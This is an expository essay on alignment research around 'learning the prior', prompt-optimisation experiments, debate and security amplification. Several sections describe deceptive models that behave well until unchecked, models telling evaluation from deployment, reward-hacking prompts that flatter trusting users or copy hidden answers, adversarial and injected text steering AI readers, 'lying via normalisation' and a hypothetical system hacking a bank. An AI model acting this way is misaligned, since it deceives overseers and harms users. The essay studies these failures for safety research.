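Suppose the learner's programming language requires every character to be typed ten times. A good program for predicting the data that takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language would then take 10,000. (The lengths are invented.) But if an interpreter for the ordinary language takes 300 characters, or 3,000 with the repetition, the good program can follow it in its normal form, for a total of 4,000. The learner will strongly favour this shorter version, so it ends up relying on a better language that it found inside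 its own.

Christiano thinks something similar could happen with reasoning. A thinking agent can rule out many hypotheses before seeing any data. For example, it can start from "I think, therefore I am" and ignore possible worlds in which nobody like it could exist. If a program containing such an agent is short enough, the learner may find that it predicts the data best by running the agent and using its predictions.

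Christiano has two worries about this. The first, which he raised earlier as a concern about inaccessible information, is that the agent's way of making good predictions may not carry over to some of the questions people most need answered. The second is that the agent might have unrelated goals and predict well only while that is useful to it. It might then do something catastrophic once people could no longer check its predictions.

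Christiano's solution is to give the learner a prior good enough that no agent inside it could do better. He hopes to get this prior from people, with Z as the readable form of what they would conclude. The argument is theoretical, and he says it's unclear how serious these problems are in practice. Barnes has the more practical concern that training only on questions people can answer may produce a human simulator, like the one in the vault example.

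A reader who accepted the argument asked how anyone could learn a safe prior using tools that might have an unsafe one. The models that imitate people's judgements are ordinary neural networks. If such networks can contain an agent that is waiting for an opportunity to act, that agent could also have an interest in distorting the judgements of plausibility. Retraining on random samples would keep those judgements accurate on average, but it wouldn't rule out the agent occasionally distorting one at a moment it chose.

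### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

The same weakness can arise without any exotic theory. Suppose people answer N questions, and the model trained on their answers then answers 10N more from the same pool. One critic imagined a model that gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. Even though this model can't distinguish training from deployment, it would probably give no catastrophic answers on the N training questions but would give one, on average, over the 10N that follow.

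With N = 10,000, the model fails on one question in 100,000. The probability that it gets through training without a failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

and the probability of at least one catastrophe during its 100,000 later answers is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

So the model will probably pass and probably still do something terrible. More random testing isn't practical. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure this rare, people would have to check about 300,000 answers, three times as many as the model will ever give.

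Christiano agreed. He wrote that random sampling bounds only average quality, and that developers need some other way to deal with failures that never appear in training. He mentioned adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make the model behave badly and then train it not to. But this works only if the testers can recognise bad behaviour. Without Z, he said, "you weren't even in the game", because nobody knew enough to judge whether an answer was good, and the model's answers weren't even right on average.

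This is a good defence of learning the prior, which was never meant to solve the whole problem. A tester with the wolf text can easily see that a model has mislabelled a husky next to a red postbox, but the tester still has to think of trying a postbox.

### Rewriting instructions instead of weights

Christiano's other worry was that competing developers won't bother to find a good Z if that is much harder than training a network on D. Researchers have since run many experiments in which a system stores what it learns as text, and these provide evidence about how well a search over text can work. The experiments had other purposes, so a language model reads the text in place of a person, and an automatic score usually replaces people's sense of what is plausible. The test questions are also mostly of the same kind as the training questions, with no equivalent of a husky on grass.

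The clearest comparison comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. Their method leaves a model's weights alone and improves its prompt, the written instructions it receives before a task. It repeats three steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool, has the model attempt a few training tasks with it, and records the reasoning, the use of tools, and any comments from the grader, such as an error message from a compiler.
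2. It gives this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
3. If the revised prompt does better on the same tasks, it joins the pool, and a larger set of tasks is used to measure how good it is.

GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that are the best so far on at least one task, because a prompt with a mediocre average may still contain a useful idea. On four sets of tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the method always revised the prompt with the best average. The way of searching also mattered a lot for the third text about huskies.

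The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt scores. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at every set of tasks. The scores are for Qwen3 8B, a small model that is now old:

| Tasks | No training | Changing weights (GRPO) | Changing text (GEPA) | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
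| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

Learning through text did better than training the weights on five of the six tests, with far fewer attempts. GEPA also used most of its attempts to choose between prompts, and learnt from only 79 to 737 of them, depending on the test. Training the weights did clearly better on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the six-point gap is about two problems. Skill at hard mathematics is plausibly difficult to put into a page of advice.

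The winning prompts are readable. For questions that need several documents, the prompt for writing the second search query began as a single line. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, including what to do when the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region. A person could easily judge whether this advice is sensible.

This is advice about how to search, but a tree also needs facts. A smaller experiment came closer to supplying them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote programs for a new kind of AMD chip that it had little information about. On average, its programs used 4.3 per cent of the chip's capacity for one type of calculation. When the compiler reported an error, the feedback could include the relevant part of the technical manual, and GEPA incorporated this material into the prompts it wrote. With just one of these prompts,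 the programs reached 26.9 per cent without the model consulting the manual. Agrawal and colleagues describe these results as early.

Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. Its average score rose by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This is encouraging because Z, which a tree could give to every node, has to be useful to someone other than the system that found it.

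In another test, they ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The prompt it found was an ordinary request with some trivia mixed in: honey never spoils, the Nile is very long, and dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder text from the instructions instead of a number. No person would react to a remark about honey in this way, so readable text can still affect a model in ways that its readers wouldn't predict. In learning the prior, the model that reads Z is trained to respond as a person would, which should prevent this as long as the imitation is good.

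### Playbooks that grow

A language model that keeps rewriting its notes may lose the information in them. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed this with an earlier method that rewrote all its notes at every step. They tested it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates simulated email, files and other everyday software. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent that the model achieved with no notes.

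Their own system, ACE, keeps the notes as a list of separate entries. One copy of the model attempts a task, another identifies lessons from the attempt, and a third writes short new entries. An ordinary program then adds these to the list, so no model can rewrite the whole list. Each entry also has two counters, for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm.

ACE outperformed other ways of adapting a model's instructions by an average of 10.6 per cent on agent tasks and 8.6 per cent on financial analysis. It could also learn from the results of its actions without correct answers, which would be useful for a tree that runs its own experiments.

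The counters roughly correspond to the part of Christiano's formula that measures fit to the data, but ACE has nothing that corresponds to Prior(Z). If ACE had learnt from Barnes's photos, an entry recommending the snow rule and an entry about wolves would each have 200 successes and no failures. A person could easily inspect and correct the list, but correcting it isn't part of the method.

A successor described in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also learns how to manage its notes, and reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. Its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. At three words to every four tokens, a person would need more than four hours to read the longest. The quality of the notes depends on the model that writes them. *RLPE* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test how well models write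 prompts, and trains one model to write them for another. This somewhat resembles Christiano's idea of training a model to propose hypotheses, but he wanted that model to imitate people, while RLPE's model learns from whatever improves the other model's performance.

### Reading what a reward teaches

People can also object to a lesson if they can read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* by applying GEPA to tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. A model trained on such tasks may learn reward hacking, which means exploiting the flaws to score well without doing what people wanted.

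The experiments used three tasks. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned points for following it. In the second, simulated users asked about doubtful beliefs, and the model earned points for agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past. In the third, the model linked words into a chain, such as rock, roll and dice, and then criticised its own work. An automatic grader read the criticism, so admitting a weakness lowered the score.

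A large majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the trick. Models that had learnt to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned the trick less consistently in their written reasoning. The prompt for the task with doubtful beliefs explicitly instructed the model to debunk the belief if the user usually consults professionals and to endorse it if the user usually acts on advice without review.

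Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions. The flawed score went down, hacking became less common, and performance on what people actually wanted improved. They point out that a whole training run produces only one prompt, so a person could reasonably inspect it.

One reader of *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* noticed "big similarities" to imitative generalisation, and knew of no experiments on the latter. The two differ mainly in when people judge the text. Biddulph and Carroll remove bad instructions after the search has finished. With Barnes's photos, that would delete the snow rule and leave no way to recognise a husky. In learning the prior, people's judgements guide the search from the start, so it can find the wolf text instead.

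Their results also show some limits of readable text. In two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Some prompts still caused hacking after the obvious instructions were gone. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". It didn't mention cheating, but it made the model copy the answer from a hint disguised as such a script.

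A learnt prompt may also omit whatever the model already did without being told. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism from the start, so the prompt didn't need an instruction to skip it. Similarly, Z contains what its readers need in addition to what they already believe, so inspecting it won't reveal a mistake they all share.

### Finding the text behind the data

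The experiment closest to Christiano's formula comes from research on a different problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studies models that pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, when a model told to love cats writes thousands of number sequences, a second model trained on them may come to prefer cats too. The researchers looked for a text that would explain the numbers.

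They searched for the instructions s that minimise the average penalty −log p(y | x, s) over the data, where x is a request to continue a sequence and y is the reply. Apart from the sign and the averaging, this is the second part of Christiano's formula, with a language model in place of the person. In theory, with enough data, the original instructions give the lowest penalty, because the average penalty is a fixed amount plus a measure of how much the replies under s differ from the replies under the original instructions.

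Their method, SALVE, has a clever way around the lack of gradients. It first replaces the instructions with 128 lists of numbers, which ordinary training can adjust until the model predicts the data well. It then asks the model to repeat its instructions in words. To make the wording reliable, it builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the four versions that fit the data best. The researchers ran SALVE and several rival methods five times on data for each of four animals, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B:

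| Instructions | Average penalty (lower is better) | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 0.410 | – |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Found by GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| Found by GCG, with a preference for fluent text | 0.517 | 0 of 20 |
| None | 0.523 | – |
| Found by OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

OPRO uses a language model to suggest prompts, somewhat like GEPA. Its suggestions were fluent and generic, and fitted the data worse than no instructions. GBDA and GCG, which use gradients to choose individual tokens, found texts that fitted fairly well but were gibberish.

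The gibberish is a good argument for the first part of Christiano's formula, because a search based only on fit would rank GBDA's nonsense above most text that a person could read. Favouring fluent text isn't an adequate substitute for people's judgement, because fluent text can still be false or irrelevant. In another test, Hu and colleagues looked for the text behind preference data selected to make models flatter their users. One of SALVE's prompts correctly recommended giving only compliments, but then added a warning about being very judgemental about carbohydrates. People would presumably have rated the prompt less plausible because of that warning.

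SALVE sometimes learnt more from the data than ordinary training, which changes a model's weights. Training two Llama models on number sequences hardly changed their favourite animal, but SALVE's search over text, using the same models and sequences, still recovered the animal.

SALVE did much less well when the trait didn't come from a text. In one version of the experiment, the researchers created the preference by altering the first model's activations directly, and SALVE named the animal far less often. In about a third of the runs, it found a text that named the animal but chose a more generic one that fit better. Hu and colleagues suspect that, in general, instructions can express less than a change to the weights can, so some of what a model could learn from the data is lost when it is put into words. SALVE's texts were typically only five to ten sentences long.

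## When the learnt text is too long for anyone to read

A person can judge ten sentences in about a minute, but a network trained on a large body of data learns more than ten sentences can hold. People using a text can match the network only if the text captures most of what the network learnt. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano therefore imagined that the text, Z, might grow to the size of a library, full of books about the world and how to reason.

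The size of Qwen3 8B, the small model from the GEPA experiments, gives a rough idea of how long the text could be. Its roughly eight billion weights, at two bytes each, take up as much storage as 27,000 books of 100,000 words. One person would need almost 90 years of full-time work to read them. Not every byte of a network is knowledge, but larger models have many times more weights, and Christiano at first thought the text might have to be far longer than the model trained to use it.

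### Finding the right page

A person can use the learnt text without reading all of it. Someone labelling a photo of a husky, for example, needs only the pages about dogs that look like the one in the photo. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) compares this to having a few hours to consult Wikipedia before answering each question.

Amplification would look things up in Z. Christiano doubted that Z could work as one long string of text, even with a model that supplied any word on request. He preferred a tree, with each description broken into slightly simpler ones until a piece is short enough for a person to read. Suppose every description lists ten parts and a page holds 300 words. The 27,000 books then contain about nine million pages, and seven choices lead from the top to any page. A model writes each description when a node requests it, so nobody has to store the full text.

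Debate is another way to use the library. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Here they would argue about what to predict for the photo if everything in Z were true, each quoting the few passages that helped its case.

The search for a good library also has to change, because editing billions of words one at a time would take too long. Christiano proposed a model that turns a fairly short list of numbers into a whole library. The search then adjusts the numbers, which have gradients, unlike words. Amplification would train this model to produce the sort of libraries that a large team of people might propose.

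One reader asked why the tree couldn't just consult the original data, D. It could for some questions, but if the answer depends on a faint pattern across all of D, the tree has to go through it all again for every such question, while the search for Z does that work once. For the hospital notes, each pass meant at least 100,000 readers. Christiano added that a tree with access to D would still have to work out what to do with the data, and do it as well as a network does.

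### Why the whole is harder to judge than a page

The search also needs an estimate of how plausible people find the library as a whole. Taken literally, this plausibility is the probability that every statement in the library is true.

Suppose Z has 1,000 statements and a person thinks each one is 99.9 per cent likely. If they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

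At 99 per cent each, it would be about 0.00004. But the statements in a library are rarely independent, and the total depends heavily on how they are related:

| The thousand statements | Any one is true | Any two are true | All are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same claim in different words | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Independent claims | 99.9% | 99.8001% | 36.8% |
| "Ticket 1 will lose", "Ticket 2 will lose" and so on, in a lottery of 1,000 tickets with one winner | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% |

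Somebody who judged the statements one at a time would give the same answers in all three cases.

*Learning the smooth prior* (Geoffrey Irving, 2022, with comments by Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger) uses Barnes's dogs to show how easily this problem arises. It considers four statements that differ only slightly, such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "A husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf", and a fifth, "Tomatoes are usually red". If each statement is 90 per cent likely, the probability that all five are true is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the four about huskies are nearly certain to be true or false together. Treating all five as independent gives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

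The error grows with the size of the library. A hundred wordings of the husky statement are about 90 per cent likely to be true together, but multiplying their probabilities gives 0.00003, which makes the text look about 34,000 times less plausible than it is. The wolf text began with a lead of only 100 to 1 over the snow text, so repetition alone could make a thorough account of wolf-like dogs rank below one line about snow.

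Sorting the statements into groups and counting each group once may not work, because there may be no clear groups. A language model can represent sentences as points in a space of numbers. Moving gradually from the husky point to the tomato point should give a long series of sentences, each closely related to its neighbours, with no clear boundary between the two subjects. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a model produced such series, although one contained "i can't do it" followed immediately by "i can do it". If Z consists of everything the model can state, a single contradiction like that makes the probability of Z zero. Attaching a probability to each statement would avoid this, but would make the total even harder to work out.

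Having people only compare two versions of the library, as Barnes suggested for shorter texts, helps because everything that stays the same cancels out. But whether a new statement is plausible can depend on any other page, and the person has to know which page to look at. The two readers with evidence about the overheated batch of tablets had the same difficulty.

### Judging a few statements at a time

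People do sum up long books in a single judgement. Irving thinks they do this by reducing the argument to a few statements whose connections they can think through. He hoped something similar might work for Z. His n-way assumption is that, for some small number n, the probabilities of all sets of n statements determine the probability of the whole.

In some settings this is true with n = 2. If a thousand measurements follow the many-variable version of the bell curve, their averages and the way each pair varies together determine everything else about them. Irving suspected that well-chosen statements might separate the rest in a similar way. For example, once we know where a wandering particle was at noon, knowing its morning path doesn't help us predict its afternoon path. He called the idea vague and didn't say how to calculate the total.

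The assumption can't be true in general. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample with a fair four-sided die, and a small change to it makes the single probabilities match as well. Roll the die once and consider three statements about the result:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Statement A: the roll is in | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Statement B: the roll is in | {1, 3} | {1, 3} |
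| Statement C: the roll is in | {1, 4} | {2, 3} |
| Probability of each statement | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | {1}, so 1/4 | {1}, so 1/4 |
| A and C | {1}, so 1/4 | {2}, so 1/4 |
| B and C | {1}, so 1/4 | {3}, so 1/4 |
| A, B and C | {1}, so 1/4 | no number, so 0 |

In the first case, rolling a 1 makes all three statements true. In the second, any two of them can be true together, but no roll makes all three true. Someone who knew the exact probability of every statement and every pair could not tell the two cases apart. A dishonest debater could point to the pairs in the second case as evidence that all three statements might well be true together.

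The same problem arises when we look at larger sets. Suppose we toss nine fair coins, then place a tenth so that the number of heads is even. All ten show heads with probability 1/512. If we instead place the tenth so that the number of heads is odd, all ten can never show heads. Yet in both cases, any nine of the ten behave exactly like nine fair coins.

The probabilities would also have to be very precise. In the lottery, exact probabilities for pairs of statements would show that the thousand statements can't all be true. But to distinguish the lottery from a thousand independent claims, a person would have to notice the difference between 99.8 and 99.8001 per cent. Irving doubted that people could give well-calibrated probabilities even for single statements.

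Shah thought ordinary debate might suffice. Suppose one debater claims that the probability of Z is 10⁻³⁰, from 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other debater accepts the first figure but says the second should be 10⁻¹¹, for a total of 10⁻²⁴. They split the disputed half again, and continue until they disagree about one sentence. A library of 27,000 books has perhaps 130 million sentences, so 27 rounds would be enough.

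The difficulty comes at the end, when the judge has to decide how likely that sentence is given all the others. One debater may say that nothing else in Z bears on whether a husky is a type of dog. Shah expected the other debater to quote any page that did, as in a debate about any large body of evidence. Irving replied that nobody had written out such a debate or shown that a person could judge it. He took this as some evidence that no method for doing so exists, or at least that finding one will take work.

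Unlike the hospital's readers, a debater has a good reason to find the one page that matters. But the second die case has no such page, because the conflict appears only when all three statements are read together. A judge could still read ten statements together, but with ten thousand, somebody would first have to find a short proof that they conflict.

### Leaving a margin for error

Shah also worried that an approximation that works today might fail once more capable debaters get good enough at searching to find a false argument that exploits the gap between the n-way assumption and the truth. He suggested three possible answers. Such arguments might not exist, or some rule might exclude them. They might exist but make Z only slightly wrong, which may not matter in practice. Or people could increase n as the systems improve.

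Irving favoured a softer version of the first, and otherwise thought that learning the prior might not work. He didn't accept that a clever enough opponent can break any inexact method. Computers round numbers, for example, but some methods have a proven limit on the error that rounding can cause, whatever the inputs. Similarly, he thought people could leave a large enough safety margin if they understood how the n-way assumption fails. The comparison is fair, but nobody has proved a similar limit for the plausibility of a library.

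A library can also be inconsistent in ways that no single conversation reveals. For example, if an epidemic will peak in one of next year's 52 weeks, a model might assign a 20 per cent chance to whichever week it is asked about. Each answer sounds reasonable, but the 52 probabilities add up to 1,040 per cent. Irving calls this strategy lying via normalisation. It works whenever a debate is too short to cover all the possibilities.

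He thought that learning the prior could help here. A system that has to estimate the plausibility of all of Z would sample questions from every part of it. Even ten randomly chosen weeks would show that the average answer is about ten times too high, and training could then lower the answers. Irving also gives an example based on an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply responds weakly. (Irving didn't vouch for the economics.) A model could recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another, and neither person would see a contradiction.

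Hubinger suggested letting a debater point out how its opponent would have answered a different question. That would expose the two recommendations, but not an inconsistency spread so widely that no short summary can show it to a person. Hubinger noted that a related proposal of his, which uses a market instead of a debate, has the same limit.

### From a library to a labelled network

Christiano was excited about learning the prior when he proposed it. He thought it could solve the problem of inaccessible information, which he considered one of the largest obstacles for amplification and debate. He added that the approach might still fail for fundamental philosophical reasons.

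About a year later he had largely given up on the enormous library. He reasoned that a network's weights are already a condensed version of D, and that Z should be about the same size as the weights because it only has to compete with them. He also came to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the network itself, and that a second model that put all of the network's knowledge into words would not be enough. This seemed really hard to him, and perhaps only a restatement of the original problem. For the moment he assumed that people had enough time to study every part of such a Z. If that worked, he expected that extending it to people with limited time would be straightforward.

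Irving took a similar view, calling it "a likely endpoint" for Z to be the weights of a network, with statements produced only when someone asks for them.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes one possible Z of this kind, a neural network with written labels for its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search would adjust the weights and labels together to find a combination that people consider plausible and that helps them predict the data. It could start from a network already trained on D, which would contain detectors for many features of dogs.

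Some of the network could then remain unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photos. Working only from a text, they would have to find the edges of objects by doing arithmetic on individual pixels, and the instructions would be immensely long. If they instead had a network whose parts reliably detect floppy ears and fluffy coats, they could run it, check which detectors respond, and reason from there.

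The labels have to be right, and the training data can't guarantee that. If every husky in D is on snow, a snow detector labelled "husky" fits the data perfectly. Barnes hopes that people will catch such mistakes by judging what is plausible. Someone who saw that the snow detector could set off the husky detector, even with no ears, tail or fur detected, would reject the connection. But if the snow detector were mislabelled "fluffy coat", the connection would look sensible, and someone would have to test it on a picture of a snowy field with no dog.

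Barnes compares this with Microscope AI, a proposal associated with the researcher Chris Olah, in which people train a network, study what it has learnt and use that knowledge themselves, but never run the network to make decisions. Learning the prior would search directly for a network that people can understand, instead of training one first and trying to understand it afterwards. Both require everything the network knows to have some readable form. Image recognition provides modest evidence for this. An OpenAI team that built tools for viewing the inside of image recognition networks learnt a lot about telling dog breeds apart. But people are unusually good at seeing, so labels may convey less in other fields.

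*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that, if Christiano and Irving are right about the weights, learning the prior may become a version of Microscope AI. That seems likely. The remaining difference is that people's judgements would shape the network during training, so it might not learn concepts that nobody can label.

### The cost of the search and the model's own aims

Even if people could judge a huge Z, finding one might take far more resources than training an ordinary network. Christiano was relatively optimistic that researchers could solve such engineering problems "unless they turn out to be impossible". But Barnes said in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) that researchers had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, only a promising direction and some wildly impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing.

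Later experiments have made the search for short texts much more practical, but the texts are still short. The longest notes from the work on agents' playbooks, at 86,000 tokens, would not fill one of the 27,000 books. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* suggests that part of the problem is that the search makes a few large changes, while ordinary training makes many small ones. Its proposals include training the model that writes the prompts, training a second model to explain what it learnt from the same task, and improving whole programs that call a model several times, the last of which would be a step towards a Z with many parts. Tools that describe a model's activations in words have also advanced the labelling of networks, but their descriptions still contain errors and omissions.

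The other objection is that a trained model may still have aims of its own. Shah pointed out that rewarding a system for generalising as people do doesn't ensure that it will. *Notes on Learning the Prior* agrees, and adds that training and test cases never come from exactly the same distribution. The dates differ, for example, and a model might learn to recognise when people can no longer modify it. Checking random answers would still help, as it does with a short Z, but it could miss rare betrayals.

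A library that exists only as a model's replies needs one more safeguard, because the model determines what people see. It might produce sensible pages while people judge the library and different ones when they use it. Christiano's answer was that the system judging plausibility can request any page, and has an incentive to request odd ones because they count against the library. It should therefore have examined, at least indirectly, every page that anyone later uses. This should deal with strange pages, but it gives less protection against a model that can detect whether people are judging the library or relying on it.

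In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving saw two ways such a system could still be safe. Judgements about a few statements at a time might be close enough to the truth that a safety margin could cover the difference. Or people might find a way to make the model act only on the knowledge they can read, which would mean giving up whatever else it had learnt.

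## Deciding how far to trust what comes in

Search engines, laboratories, trained models and learnt text can give a tree facts that it could not reach by reasoning, but they can also give it mistakes and material that somebody planted. Suppose the hospital's readers want to know whether the overheated batch of tablets is contaminated, and one of them finds a page about it on the manufacturer's website. The tree has to decide how far to trust that page.

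### Three kinds of bad input

The simplest problem is a false statement. The page might give the wrong batch number because of a typing error or a lie, and a node can catch this by finding the right number elsewhere.

A page can also mislead readers while containing nothing but true statements. Suppose a laboratory test passes a clean batch 95 per cent of the time and a contaminated batch 10 per cent of the time. If the manufacturer runs one test and publishes the result whatever it is, a pass favours "clean" by 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5 to 1. Now suppose the manufacturer runs ten tests and publishes a single pass if there is one. A clean batch will almost certainly provide a pass to publish, but a contaminated batch will also provide one with probability

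1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so the published pass favours "clean" by only about 1.5 to 1. The page looks the same in both cases. Checking that the test really took place won't help, because it did. The node needs to know how the manufacturer chose what to publish.

People can also write text to steer whoever reads it. A person might be steered by a threat, or by an argument that is much more convincing than it should be. Text aimed at an AI system is often a passage in a web page or email that looks like an instruction from the user. Such text may contain no claim about tablets to fact-check, and it may corrupt the node that was supposed to check it.

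A closed tree can meet all of these through its question, because whoever asks can include a false premise, attach only the documents that favour one answer, or write something manipulative. The nodes can also produce manipulative text themselves, since a search through thousands of arguments for the most convincing one may find an argument that convinces people for bad reasons. Opening the tree exposes it to many more authors, some of whom have something to gain by misleading it. A frozen copy of the web at least stops them from changing a page once they see what the nodes are looking for.

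### Making a group harder to corrupt than its members

Christiano was working on the problem of steering text as early as 2016, and he distinguished it from failures that happen by chance. If each node has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to sabotage the work on any given day, the others can outvote a saboteur. But if a clever argument would turn the person into a saboteur, showing it to ten copies of that person produces ten saboteurs. Security amplification means combining many nodes into a system that is harder to corrupt with a bad input than any one node. Christiano thought the best measure of security was how hard it is to find a bad input. If finding one is hard enough, it doesn't matter in practice that some exist.

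A model trained to imitate a person also inherits that person's weaknesses. Christiano hoped to alternate security amplification with distillation, so that each new model would inherit fewer of them. This would do nothing about weaknesses that the training itself introduces.

His method, meta-execution, is a version of strong HCH in which no node reads the whole input. Everything is stored as messages, each a short text that may contain pointers to other messages or to nodes. A node starts with one message in view. It can open a pointer, start another node, send a node a question, or finish by replying. For example, a node judging an argument might receive "Does [1] follow from [2] and [3]?" and ask other nodes about the three parts without opening them.

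Suppose some unknown three-word phrase makes the person behave badly. In meta-execution, a different node can read each word and answer questions about it, while other nodes work out how the words fit together, so no node has to see the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get the nodes to write the phrase themselves, and the nodes can make that harder by varying their wording at random.

Christiano later sketched a more general argument. Let µ(Q) be the probability that a person asked to pick a question at random would pick Q, and define the complexity of Q as

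k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so that unlikely questions count as complex. Half the time, the person picks by thinking of some other question and choosing one of its N subquestions at random. If Q′ is a subquestion of Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

For example, "When did this event happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If every question has 16 subquestions, and 100 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion Q′, then Q′ is at least 100/32 (about three) times as likely as any one of them, and therefore simpler. With 16 subquestions, splitting a question is sure to simplify it when each subquestion could have come from more than 32 equally likely questions, and so leaves out more than 5 bits of information about the original.

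If the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the smallest questions the tree needs, the nodes can keep splitting questions until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. The group then resists attacks that would corrupt one member, and a group of such groups resists even more attacks. Christiano was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one and expected somebody to improve it.

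Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He didn't feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he didn't know at what number between the two attacks would start to appear. People could test the lower figure. Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would need 50 years to write 10⁸. But Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would reduce the 50 years to between three weeks and five years.

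Some attacks might survive any amount of splitting. An argument could remain convincing even after the person studies an outline of how they evaluated it, then an outline of that evaluation, and so on. Christiano found it very hard to think of a wrong argument like this, and wasn't sure that one would count as an attack. His larger doubt was whether meta-execution could work at all. He later added that it can't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

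Even if meta-execution worked, it would address only text that steers the node reading it. It could make selective evidence harder to notice, because a node that sees one test result can't tell that nine others are missing. A node higher up would have to ask how many tests there were.

### What a person loses by seeing only a few words

Another researcher calculated how little a node could read under Christiano's limits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, and about seven words give 10³⁰ possibilities. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so the same numbers of possibilities correspond to roughly 10 to 38 words of it. For a picture in sixteen shades of grey, they correspond to 6 to 24 pixels.

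With so few possible inputs, someone could in principle write down the person's response to each one and replace the person with a table of those responses. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of such tables could do a job should therefore doubt that this version of the tree could. The researcher concluded that such a system would no longer learn from people how to reason. Instead, people would first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning, which the system would then learn.

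People find translation hard to break into explicit steps, so it shows what would be lost in this tree, where no node reads a whole sentence. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse, and that after enough splitting the tree might know no French and have to consult a dictionary. He proposed to keep splitting anyway, and thought the loss was potentially acceptable if the tree could learn to get what it needed from outside, including from human experts.

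One critic doubted that such a tree could match a neural translator unless people carried out the network's arithmetic by hand. As a test, the critic offered a 20-word sentence, chosen for its subtle ambiguity, about some undisciplined children in a class who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano replied that nodes could split the sentence at each of the 19 gaps between its words, list the likely meanings of both parts, and ask which meanings fit together. He thought the nodes might discover the sentence's second meaning only by searching a very large database of how people use such phrases.

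The critic also pointed out that this route requires explicit knowledge of linguistics, which may be harder for a model to learn than translation itself. Christiano agreed that iterated amplification has this limitation in general. He was encouraged by a game in which two debaters disagree about what is in a picture and defend their claims with simpler and simpler ones, until the judge looks at a single pixel. He had played three rounds and believed an honest debater could win quite easily. This is some reason for optimism about pictures, but three rounds is a very small test.

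The same loss could affect a node's understanding of what people want. Much of what we know about how to interpret a request, and what the requester would object to, is as hard to put into words as a translator's skill. A node that sees a few words at a time would tend to take requests literally and might not notice when one was ambiguous. The critic imagined a user asking an AI system to make some money, and the system hacking into a bank without realising that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano thought a competent system would probably avoid such an obvious mistake.

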